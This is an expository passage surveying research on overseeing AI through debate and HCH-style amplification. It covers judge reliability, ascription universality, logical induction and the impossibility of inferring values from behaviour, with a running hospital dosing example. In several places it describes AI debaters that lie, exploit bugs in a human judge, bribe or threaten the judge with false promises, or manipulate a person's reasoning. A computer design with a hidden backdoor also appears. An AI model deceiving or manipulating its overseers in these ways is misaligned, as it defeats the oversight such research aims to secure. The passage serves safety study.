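In its model, the debaters receive a question xₜ in each round t, for instance whether a particular patient should switch to the new dosing rule. One of them, the Proposer, predicts yes or no, and then the two exchange n arguments each. The judge, v\*, returns a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the right answer, h\*(xₜ). They know a class V of possible judges but not which one they face. A judge *validates* a set of answers h if, for every question x, there is exactly one answer y that a Proposer can defend against every reply, and y is h(x):

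∃p¹ ∀r¹ … ∃pⁿ ∀rⁿ : v(x, p¹, r¹, …, pⁿ, rⁿ) = y.

Each p is one of the Proposer's arguments and each r is a reply. The model assumes v\* validates h\* and counts how often the Proposer's prediction differs from h\*.

The main theorem concerns debaters who cooperate, choosing the arguments on both sides to learn as much as possible from the judge. If they use no randomness, they can keep their total mistakes below a finite limit exactly when a quantity called the *debate learning dimension* is finite, and the best limit they can guarantee equals that dimension:

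DLdim(V, n) = sup_T min_q max_h m(h, q).

The formula can be read as a game between the debaters and an opponent. The opponent picks the questions and the verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, but must always leave at least one judge in V who could have given those verdicts. T is a tree of the opponent's plans, with a branch for everything the debaters might do. The path q records what the debaters actually do, h is any set of answers still consistent with the verdicts along q, and m(h, q) is the number of the debaters' predictions that would be mistakes if h were true. If the dimension is three, the best debaters never make more than three mistakes, however many questions they face, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

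The paper suggests that cooperative debaters might learn better than opposed ones, and gives an example in which cooperative debaters make at most one mistake while opposed ones can be wrong half the time forever. The example gives weaker support than it seems to, because the opposed Proposer keeps guessing at random on a question whose answer the judge has already revealed. The paper counts this strategy as optimal because it considers only the Proposer's worst-case losses, and another question in the example makes those losses just as large for any Proposer. A Proposer who remembered the verdict would also be optimal by that standard, and would make at most one mistake.

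The results about unreliable judges are more worrying, and they imply that a judge has to be consistent as well as capable. For any dimension d, there is a class of judges for which k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers except for k corrupted ones, the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of corruption. In one of the paper's examples, a sound verdict on a new question matches the truth three times out of four, whatever the debaters say. If a random third of the verdicts are always wrong, then only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of all verdicts match the truth, so they carry no information and the debaters can do no better than chance.

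The model doesn't measure whether a judge understands the question. A judge who says yes to everything validates the answer "yes" to every question, and debaters who know they face this judge have nothing left to learn. The paper assumes that the judge validates the truth, but that is the ability a definition of "intelligent" is supposed to describe.

### Knowing everything the supervised system knows

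Christiano's *ascription universality* defines that ability for a whole group of answerers. In *Towards formalizing universality*, A is a question-answering system, such as HCH or a debate with a human judge, and C is a computation, such as a neural network in training. Roughly, A is universal if it is better informed than any C that is simple enough.

An observer can find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so the observer has to ascribe beliefs to it. If C plays chess, the observer could assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects a certain line to favour black. If C returns 1 for a number and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, the observer could say that C knows the number is prime. Different methods produce different beliefs. Christiano requires A to be better informed than C by every reasonable method, rather than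 choosing one.

He could not define "better informed" as "more accurate about everything". Even somebody who learns a true fact will probably move further from the truth on some other matter. His definition instead uses the viewpoint of an assessor whose expectations are 𝔼. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, *dominates* another, 𝔼², from this viewpoint if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ, which means roughly any simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the assessor learns about what the two believe, they still expect X to be what 𝔼¹ expects on average.

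Suppose the risk of a serious bleed under the new dosing rule depends on a patient's kidneys and weight, and the four groups of patients are equally common.

| | Low weight | Normal weight | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak kidneys | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Healthy kidneys | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Average | 35% | 15% | 25% |

The assessor knows the table but has not met the patient. A team of pharmacists (𝔼¹) knows only the patient's kidney function, and a computer program (𝔼²) has only the patient's weight. X is 1 if the patient bleeds and 0 if not. The pharmacists say 35%, and an assessor who hears only this should agree. Let Φ be the fact that the pharmacists' figure is above 30% and the program's is below 20%. Given Φ, the patient must have weak kidneys and normal weight, so the left side of the equation is 25% while the right side is 35%. The pharmacists therefore do not dominate the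 program, although their figures are right on average.

If the pharmacists weigh the patient, their figure becomes 25%, and the assessor no longer has a reason to depart from it after hearing the program's 15%. The equation now holds for this X whatever the assessor learns about the two figures. The pharmacists had to take in all the useful information the program had, but they did not have to find any mistake in the program.

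No fixed group could dominate every computation, because someone can always write a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore uses a family of systems in which the size of each system, A[C], depends on the complexity of the computation C. He hopes A[C] only needs to be slightly more powerful than C, for example that HCH with a budget of kn dominates HCH with a budget of n for some constant k. In practical versions, A[C] may also examine C itself. For example, debaters may see a neural network's weights and activations during training. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs A[C] states dominate all the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

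The answerers are intelligent enough if the family built from them is universal. Universality is much closer than membership of P to what a supervisor needs. In Christiano's example, C proposes a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use. If the backdoor would work, a universal A[C] knows about it.

### Reasonable ascriptions and the assessor's viewpoint

Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in the definition. As a guideline, he says the method of ascribing beliefs should not do the hard work itself. A method that credited a pocket calculator with every theorem of arithmetic would violate this guideline, because the method would have to find the theorems. But if C simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, it is hard to say whether C has beliefs about Alice and Bob or only about atoms. Christiano assumes for the sake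 of argument that some reasonable method ascribes beliefs about the people. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected that outputs alone do not determine the beliefs of an imperfect reasoner.

The assessor's viewpoint is a bigger problem, because both sides of the equation are the assessor's expectations and neither depends on the truth. An assessor who wrongly believed that some four-year-olds knew everything about blood thinners could find that the children dominated a good medical textbook. Christiano defends the subjective condition by pointing out that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for that expectation has dealt with the worry. This standard is sensible if the assessor is careful, but somebody has to judge whether the assessor is careful.

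The condition is also too strict in one respect, because A has to know every fact that the assessor knows. Wei Dai gave the example of a random number that the assessor has just thought of. He proposed comparing only how much Φ adds once the assessor has heard A's estimate:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Christiano replied with a case where the new equation also fails. Suppose the assessor knows which of two wards a patient is on but not the risk on each ward, while the pharmacists know the risks but not the patient's ward. The pharmacists' figure for the patient blends the two risks. If the assessor then learns the pharmacists' figure for the right ward, the assessor will change their mind, so the equation fails.

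An obvious remedy is to assess universality from the viewpoint of someone who knows less. Christiano thinks people should be fairly happy with a system that they would expect to work well if they knew little chemistry, even though it might still cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee. But he acknowledges that the argument could become circular, because someone must decide when the limited viewpoint is good enough. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief and independent of any assessor, but concedes that philosophers have long worked on that problem without solving it well enough for his purposes.

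### Whether many limited answerers can reach any conclusion

Christiano hopes that adults have crossed a threshold of intelligence above which enough copies of them, with enough time, could understand anything a machine can. In one sense this threshold is very low, because the clerks in Hubinger's proof could run any program by looking up one rule at a time, without knowing what the program was for. But they could also run a program that gives bad advice about blood thinners, and following the rules would not help them notice that the advice was bad. The group must also be able to work out which computations to trust, which is a harder requirement.

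Christiano describes how a group of copies might reach C's conclusions without any member having special knowledge. Suppose C has searched through many sets of rules and found one that predicts past events well, including the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Even if none of the copies has met Bob, they can calculate how probable the record would be if the rules were true, use Bayes' theorem to conclude that the rules are probably right, and then follow C's deductions from them. Christiano is much more worried about methods that work for no reason anybody can follow. The group would have to learn from the record that such a method is reliable, and also discover what the quantities inside it refer to.

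People have skills of this opaque kind too, as Wei Dai showed with translation. Somebody who has read thousands of English sentences and their French versions can translate a new one well, but may be able to use that skill only on a whole sentence. If each copy sees only a few words, the skill is lost. Christiano accepted this, and wrote that with enough splitting the group might not know French at all and have only general advice, such as to consult a dictionary. He would still split tasks because small questions are safer.

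He suggested that the copies could reconstruct a sentence's meaning by asking whether a phrase is an idiom, what it might mean and how the grammar combines its parts. Wei Dai doubted that this could match a neural network trained on pairs of sentences. The only way he knew to equal such a translator was for the copies to imitate the network's individual operations, with each person acting as a "human neuron" and ignoring everything they knew about French. He also pointed out that machines had learned to translate without learning to apply linguistics, so working through explicit grammar might be harder than translating directly. The group would also have trouble correcting its mistakes, because a copy who sees only three words can't notice that the whole output sentence sounds wrong, as a bilingual programmer could.

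Christiano thinks the group can lose some skills and still be intelligent enough, as long as it can learn from outside sources, such as a collection of translated books, and store what it learns in a form that no single copy has to read. Wei Dai replied that the skills needed to understand a request may be just as hard to put into words. A group that sees requests only in pieces could take them too literally without realising that they were ambiguous, and he did not see what the group would then add beyond training a model directly on the outside sources.

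A pharmacist may have a similar skill, such as sensing from a glance at a patient's chart that the dose is wrong before they can say why. If ten copies of the pharmacist each see only one number from the chart, none of them will sense this. They might recover the skill by studying thousands of old charts together, but one of them would first have to suspect that the numbers show more in combination than they do separately.

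## What it means for an answerer to be reasonable

An answerer can mean well and know enough, and still draw foolish conclusions from what they know. The word "reasonable" is presumably there to exclude this, but it could refer to at least four qualities. An answerer's beliefs may be coherent, meaning that they don't contradict one another. Their confidence may be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims they consider 70% likely turn out to be true. They may respond properly to arguments, changing their mind when an argument deserves it and only as far as it deserves. Or they may behave sensibly whatever message they receive, which seems to be what Christiano had in mind when he imagined limiting the human to inputs they could handle "reasonably". (John Rawls's account of a reasonable judge, which he wrote for ethics, mixes several of these.)

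A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. One example is a coherent fanatic, such as a pharmacist who is 99.9% sure that the old dosing rule is safer and believes that any trial favouring the new rule is almost certainly fraudulent. Each such trial raises their estimate of fraud but doesn't change their view of the rule. The pharmacist holds consistent probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. But no trial could change their mind, and if they are this sure about every rule they have grown used to, they will be wrong far more often than once in a thousand.

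Another pharmacist knows that 30% of proposed dosing rules turn out to be improvements, and gives that probability whenever anyone asks about one. This pharmacist is perfectly calibrated but ignores the evidence about each rule. A colleague weighs every argument correctly, but says on Monday that the new rule has a 60% chance of being safer and on Tuesday that it has a 60% chance of not being safer, because the two questions came on different forms. Someone who refers every question to a specialist will never act rashly, whatever message they receive, but a good argument won't persuade them either.

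Calibration is the easiest of the four to measure, since a tester needs only a set of questions with known answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists as one goal of debate a judge calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes. If that is a goal, it can't also be an assumption in a safety argument.

### What a contradiction costs

Philosophers test coherence with imaginary bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false, and a pharmacist will pay any price up to the probability they give the claim. If they give 0.6 to "the new rule causes fewer serious bleeds" and 0.6 to its denial, they will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each. They spend $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays $1, so they lose 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If their two probabilities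 added up to 0.8 instead, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem behind the example: someone can make a Dutch book against any set of betting prices that breaks the rules of probability. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that, with some restrictions on the bets, nobody can do so if the prices obey the rules. The encyclopedia adds that a possible loss may not prove anybody irrational, because people can refuse to bet, and reversing the bets would guarantee a profit for the person whose prices break the rules.

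Contradictions also do damage in HCH, even though nobody bets against the answerers there. If one copy of the pharmacist says that the new rule is probably safer and another says that it probably isn't, the recommendation depends on how the question was worded. The copies can't avoid this by refusing to bet, because they answer whatever question they receive. A model that had learned to choose the subquestions could steer the recommendation through their wording.

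Full coherence is nevertheless too much to ask. The rules of probability require a person to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but nobody has worked it out. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, including this one, so a coherent person must be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1. Recursive oversight exists because people haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know, so no human answerer could meet a definition of "reasonable" that requires them to have done so.

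### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker requirement, which a computer can meet. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price each day is the probability the reasoner gives the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. Traders buy and sell shares, each following a strategy that some algorithm can produce in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if their possible losses are limited but their possible gains are not. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if none of these traders exploits its prices.

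Suppose the reasoner prices a claim and its denial at 60 cents each, every day. A trader sells one share of each, takes $1.20 and owes $1. After a thousand days the trader is $200 ahead, and the profit keeps growing without limit, so this reasoner fails. If the reasoner corrects its prices on the fifty-first day, the trader's winnings stop at $10 and the reasoner can still pass. The criterion allows any finite number of contradictions.

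Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion has many consequences. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if nobody has a quick way to compute the digit. Its beliefs become fully coherent in the limit, and it gives more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones. The paper also lists drawbacks: the algorithm wastes computing power, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to have any effect.

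This criterion rules out some fanatics whom plain coherence allows. If someone is repeatedly 99.9% sure of claims that are later disproved, a trader can make unlimited money by betting against them. But the criterion doesn't rule out a person who stays 99.9% sure of a claim that nobody can ever settle, and the hospital's question of how many extra bleeds are worth one fewer clot may well be impossible to settle.

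### HCH as a single frame

Demski used these ideas to compare HCH with a reasoner that improves. He starts with the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that predicts the output of programs, including programs that consult the device. Given a program A and a probability p, the oracle returns 1 if A outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random, which avoids a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. If it returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are allowed.

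With such an unlimited oracle, Hugh could ask for the result of any computation and would be logically omniscient. *Bounded Oracle Induction* therefore uses a *bounded* reflective oracle, which has to be accurate only about programs that finish within a time limit and that consult it only about other programs under the same limit. The limit has to cover the whole chain of consultations because, as *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains, a program that could give itself exponentially more time at each step could eventually simulate any program. HCH has similar limits if each copy has an hour and a fixed number of questions. Demski treats HCH and computation with a bounded oracle as interchangeable. HCH is a computation with a bounded oracle in which a simulated human consults only simulations of themselves, and the people in HCH could carry out any other such computation by hand.

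The next step is to add a market, where the traders are now strategies for answering questions with the oracle's help. Each strategy can query the market as a whole for its current answer, much as Hugh asks a copy of himself, and feedback on earlier questions shifts weight towards the strategies that did well. *Bounded Oracle Induction* constructs a market like this and states that no trader working within the time limit can exploit it. Most of the trading strategies in the original proofs carry over to the new market, but two need adapting, and it is only a conjecture that this is possible.

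In this picture, the entire tree of copies in HCH, however large, is a single day of the market. Demski calls it a "freeze-frame" of a longer process of deliberation. The pharmacist who asked about harm and workload separately, and so missed the mistakes that affect patients with weak kidneys, will split every similar question the same way, and so will all the copies. Giving this HCH another HCH to consult changes nothing, because it already had one. In the market, a strategy that considered harm and workload together could gain influence after a few bad results.

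One commenter replied that HCH deliberates, whereas logical inductors proceed by trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimises for the criterion rather than for what the person wants, and malicious strategies can do harm a fixed number of times before the guarantee applies. Demski thought the two were hard to distinguish, since weighing several hypotheses by Bayes' rule seems to count as both. The objection does not undermine his broader point that being the human in HCH is difficult, and that people get better at difficult things with practice, which HCH does not allow.

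### Would people repair their own Dutch books?

Demski also suggested an assumption about the human that might bring the two ideas together. It is that people who thought the matter over would eventually spot and repair any Dutch book that a computer could efficiently find in HCH's answers. He hoped that something like this could guarantee the kind of self-trust that logical inductors have. The pharmacist would then have a reason, by their own standards, to defer to whatever they would conclude after more thought, which is most of what people want from considered judgement. He offered no proof, and wrote that he did not know how to fit a human into the framework.

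The assumption's one merit as a definition of "reasonable" is that it doesn't mention correct answers, so it could serve as a premise in a safety argument without making the argument circular.

The word "eventually" is a problem because HCH is frozen, so nothing in it changes over time. For the word to apply, somebody would have to describe a series of HCHs in which the person learns something between one and the next. Even then, "eventually" sets no deadline. The hospital has to decide about the dosing rule this year, and an answerer who will eventually resolve every contradiction may not have resolved the one about this rule by then.

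Noticing "any" Dutch book is also a demanding requirement. The logical induction algorithm meets its criterion by running a vast number of strategies, most of them useless, because it has no way to tell in advance which ones will be needed. A person who looks back over their answers will see that 0.6 and 0.6 are inconsistent. They may never see a contradiction scattered over ten thousand answers, even if a computer could find it in an afternoon. Testers could try particular Dutch books on people, but no finite test could confirm that people would catch every possible one.

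The guarantee would also concern whether the system trusts its later opinions, not whether those opinions are true. The coherent fanatic also expects to agree with their future self, so a hospital that hired the fanatic would get a system with well-founded confidence in its own later opinions about the old dosing rule.

### What an honest judge does to a debate

A debate judge faces a different problem. They have to decide what to believe when two AI models contradict each other, and they can't check most of what either one claims. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, argued that judges train the debaters badly if they follow the natural policy of backing whichever answer seems more likely to be true.

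In his example, people can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is what a long list of numbers adds up to. As in the debate about counting primes, a good debater is supposed to claim a total for each half of the list, so that the dispute narrows to a pair of numbers the judge can add. Early in training, however, the judge has no reason to trust either debater's claims about the halves. The transcript contains many unsupported claims and one or two sums the judge has checked, which provide almost no evidence about the total. An honest judge therefore ignores the claims about the halves, so the debaters gain nothing by splitting the list and don't learn to do it. They also gain little by catching an opponent in a lie, since that is only weak evidence for their own answer.

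Late in training, the opposite problem appears. The debater who answers first can pick the best answer, so the judge comes to expect the first debater to be right and the second to be lying. The judge then gives little weight to the second debater's accusations. Even a proven lie by the first debater may be a slip that doesn't affect the answer, so the judge no longer punishes the behaviour that training was supposed to remove.

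Demski considered other policies. Under one, the judge treats every claim as true until somebody refutes it, and every refutation as sound until somebody refutes that, but this rewards whoever speaks last. Under another, the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses, so the safest plan is to say nothing the judge can check. Demski wrote a parody in which one debater states a total, refuses to explain it, calls the opponent a liar and wins.

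Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, defended honest judging. Kosoy proposed asking yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, so that the judge has no reason to trust one more than the other. To make up for the weak early feedback, Kosoy would add other training data, such as debates between humans. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his worry. The proposal leaves open whether debaters can usually expose a false claim in the time they have.

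### Christiano's rule for lengths 0, 1 and 2

Christiano answered Demski with a rule that depends on how many rounds remain. If no rounds remain, the judge makes their best guess from what they have read. If N + 1 rounds remain and neither debater challenges the other's statements, the judge answers as though each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length N. If either debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement with one round fewer, and the judge decides on that statement alone. The last part comes from the rules that OpenAI's researchers were using at the end of 2019, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues.

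Suppose the question is how many serious bleeds the hospital's wards recorded, and the judge can only look up and add two figures.

At length 0, the judge can answer a question about two wards. Wards A and B recorded 3 and 5, so the total is 8. If the judge is asked about four wards at this length, it should guess and say that it is guessing.

In a debate of length 1, the debaters can handle four wards. Bob says the total is 20, with 10 from wards A and B and 10 from wards C and D. Alice challenges the first figure, the judge adds 3 and 5 and gets 8, and Bob loses. If Alice instead says the total is 18, from 8 and 10, and Bob challenges neither figure, the judge assumes that each would have passed a check and adds them.

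At length 2 there are eight wards. Alice says 32, with 18 on the first four and 14 on the rest. If Bob doubts the 14, they hold a length-1 debate about it. Otherwise, the judge accepts 18 and 14 because Alice could have defended either at length 1, by splitting it into pairs that she could have defended at length 0. Each extra round doubles the number of wards, so a debate of length 20 could cover about two million without the judge ever adding more than two numbers.

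Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the judge relies on one debater to search the other's tree of claims for a flaw.

The judge's confidence is only as reliable as the search, and Christiano concedes that his assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end, he writes, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. Two conflicting answers can both survive a debate of length N, and he calls what a judge may conclude in that case an open research question. He didn't consider this a bottleneck in practice, because a debater who gives reasons simple enough to check usually beats one who doesn't.

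Under this rule, whether a judge responds properly to an argument depends on the debaters as well as the judge. Accepting 18 and 14 without looking is sensible if Bob is skilled and wants to win, but gullible if Bob is half-trained. We couldn't distinguish these cases by testing the judge alone. Christiano expects the rule and honest judging to converge once debate works and judges know it works, but a developer can't assume this during training, when the debaters are still learning from the judge's verdicts.

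In a later post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski asks less of the judge, who assesses each new argument on its merits and assumes only that nobody will refute it. A debater gains one point for convincingly refuting an argument and loses two for being convincingly refuted. If every bad argument has a convincing refutation, honest play is stable, because a debater who lies risks losing two points. Demski acknowledges that good arguments might also have convincing but false refutations, in which case dishonest play could be just as stable.

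Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated in the comments what ordinary debate requires of its human. Every question must have a tree of smaller questions whose lowest answers the human can verify, and the human must never approve a wrong answer when the answers beneath it are right. HCH and amplification require more, because the human must also find the tree. Shah's condition is the most exact account in this literature of responding properly to arguments, though it applies only where the smaller questions have right answers.

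### A judge who updates correctly and is still wrong

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gave the judge almost every virtue a statistician could want and asked whether the truth would win. In their model the world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is the value of some function f of those features. Both debaters know the whole world. They give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for N rounds, which makes 2N features in all. They cannot lie about a feature, because the model assumes that an opponent would expose the lie. The judge begins with the correct probabilities for every possible world and ends with

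f̂ = 𝔼[f | the revealed features].

The first debater's score is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second's is the negative of that, so each wants the judge's final belief to be close to their own answer.

If f depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. But if f depends on N + 1 features, the worst-case error is as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

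Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the new dosing rule is safe only if three conditions all hold, each with a prior probability of 1%, and all three do hold. In a two-round debate, the honest debater can show only two of them. The opponent talks about something irrelevant, and the judge correctly calculates that the rule has a 1% chance of being safe.

Other questions make the judge change their mind repeatedly. Suppose five drug interactions each have a 1% chance of being present, and each one that is present reverses which rule is safer. The new rule is then better only if an odd number are present, so the judge starts at about 5% for the new rule. Learning that one interaction is present moves them to 96%, a second moves them to 3%, and a third moves them to 98%. Each update is correct and leaves the judge very confident. A debater can also waste the honest side's time by raising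 an unlikely problem, such as a faulty laboratory test, that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain that the laboratory repeated the test.

The dosing example exposes a weakness in this model's judge, who updates on the features they see but never asks why the debaters chose them. A single failed condition would have been enough to reject the new rule, yet an opponent who knew everything and wanted to win didn't point to one. A judge who noticed this would conclude that all three conditions held. Christiano's rule relies on the same kind of inference from silence. This inference helps less with the drug interactions, where no single fact would settle the matter for either side.

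Kovařík and Carey found two kinds of question on which a debate can come close to the truth before the debaters have presented all the relevant facts. In one kind, the facts are independent pieces of evidence, so each multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters present their strongest facts first. Suppose the odds start even, three facts each double the odds in favour of the new rule, and one fact divides them by four. After one round the odds are 2 to 1 against the rule. The opponent has no more evidence, so after three rounds the odds are 2 to 1 in favour, which is correct. The error at any point depends on how much evidence each side has yet to present.

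In the other kind, the importance of successive features shrinks quickly. If each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is a bound on how much the answer can vary between worlds. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most L/16.

They also propose a check that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which is to run the debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time. If that changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The hospital could run this check on the dosing rule. Passing is only weak evidence that a debate is close to the truth, though, because in the extreme version of the three-condition example, where each condition has a prior probability of zero, the order makes no difference and the judge is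 still completely wrong.

Kovařík and Carey's judge receives only true statements of fact. Real debaters can send a human judge anything they can put into words, and Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater might find a "bug" in the judge, or use bribes and threats. The debater doesn't have to be able to carry these out. For example, a model could bribe the pharmacist by convincing them that it can double the ward's budget, even if it has no money to give.

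## Why behaviour alone cannot separate good reasoning from values

Kovařík and Carey could calculate how wrong their judge was because they had specified both what the judge wanted and how the judge reasoned. Nobody has specified both for a real pharmacist. A pharmacist who recommends waiting before adopting the new dosing rule may have misread the trial, or read it correctly and care more about bleeds than clots. A definition of a good answerer has to separate these cases, and the obvious way to do so is to watch what the pharmacist does in many situations.

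In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to infer an irrational agent's preferences. Their paper does not discuss recursive oversight, but it provides the strongest formal support for Shimi's suggestion that defining a good answerer is as hard as defining human values.

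### One pharmacist, five explanations

A *policy*, π, lists what a person would do in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

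Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy π and how the world responds to every action. More observation can't teach this observer anything, so the only remaining task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

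Suppose a pharmacist has to answer "adopt" or "wait" about a new rule after reading one of two true summaries of the same table. The pharmacist answers "adopt" after reading that the groups were closely matched apart from kidney function, but "wait" after reading that the patients on the new rule had healthier kidneys from the start. At least five different pairings of reasoning and values fit this behaviour.

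| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious but easily reassured | 1 for "wait", 0 for "adopt" | Picks the higher reward unless the wording is reassuring | "Adopt" |
| Keen but easily alarmed | 1 for "adopt", 0 for "wait" | Picks the higher reward unless the wording is alarming | "Wait" |
| Perfect planner, fitted reward | 1 for whichever answer the pharmacist gives to each summary, 0 for the other | Picks the higher reward | None |
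| Planner that ignores reward | 0 for everything | Gives these two answers whatever the reward | None |
| Perverse planner, reversed reward | −1 for whichever answer the pharmacist gives to each summary, 0 for the other | Picks the lower reward | Both |

The last three rows are the paper's *degenerate* pairs, which most people would dismiss at once. But the top two rows both describe ordinary people, and they differ on which answer was the mistake.

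A system that guesses the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. Suppose that adopting is worth 1 and waiting −1, or the other way round, and the system can't tell which. Whichever it picks, it may lose 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average in either case, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

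### Why simpler explanations are not better ones

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, K(p, R), as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. They show that the degenerate pairs are always nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

To see why, take the simplest pair that fits the pharmacist. Apply its planner to its reward, which produces the policy π. Then add a short instruction to return π whatever the reward, and attach a reward of zero. The result is the planner that ignores reward, and the added instructions are the same few lines for any person, however complicated. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs. Let c be the largest number of bits that any of these conversions, or reversing both parts of a pair, can add. For every compatible pair (p,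 R),

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Reversing both parts of a pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

The size of c depends on the programming language. In a language designed so that the program "0" stands for the correct explanation of the pharmacist and every other explanation takes millions of bits, c would be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is intuitively low, and they do not calculate c for any real language.

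If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, as is usual, simplicity can favour a pair over its reverse by at most 2ᶜ to 1. For c = 10, that is about a thousand to one, but nothing guarantees that simplicity favours the correct pair. A program that predicts the pharmacist might count the expected bleeds and choose the option with the fewest. The shortest way to split that program into a reward and a planner is to set the reward equal to the number of bleeds and have the planner pick the lowest reward. This describes someone who wants bleeds but always chooses the option expected to cause the fewest. The sensible reading, in which the pharmacist wants to prevent bleeds, is longer because it needs an extra minus sign. More data would not help, because both readings predict everything the pharmacist does.

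Adding running time to the measure of complexity does not help either, because a planner that ignores reward runs about as fast as the policy it returns. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect mixtures of them to meet this requirement. For example, a planner could ignore reward in some situations and follow a fitted reward in the rest.

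They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a full explanation has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational, and the same person may judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

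These are good reasons to think that the right explanation is complex, but the pharmacist's behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that predicts it might work by representing what the pharmacist really wants and how they go wrong, and the right explanation would then be among the simplest. Even then, simplicity would be a poor guide, because the result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture.

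### Mistakes and values constrain each other

If we know the reward, we can identify the person's mistakes. The *regret* of a person's answer is the reward of the best available answer minus the reward of theirs, and an answer with positive regret is a mistake. If the pharmacist values waiting at 1 and adopting at 0, "adopt" has a regret of 1.

Conversely, a list of mistakes largely reveals the values used to judge them. With only two possible answers, calling one a mistake means calling the other better. Suppose someone lists the pharmacist's mistakes over thousands of possible dosing rules, and counts "adopt" as a mistake whenever a rule causes more than one serious bleed for every three clots it prevents. That person has judged one bleed to be as bad as three clots. With many possible answers, a list of mistakes reveals less, because it shows only that some other answer would have been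 better.

So nobody can fully define good reasoning about dosing before specifying the values. The same problem arises in identifying attacks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that manipulates or coerces a person into new behaviour. That behaviour fits both a rational person who values different things when manipulated and a person with unchanged values whose reasoning the system has overridden. They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour has high regret, which can't be calculated without first knowing the person's reward. If an AI debater talks the pharmacist into adopting the rule, the pharmacist's answer alone won't show whether this was persuasion or an attack.

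They acknowledge that, under their definition, failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding that person. A robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would therefore take control away from them.

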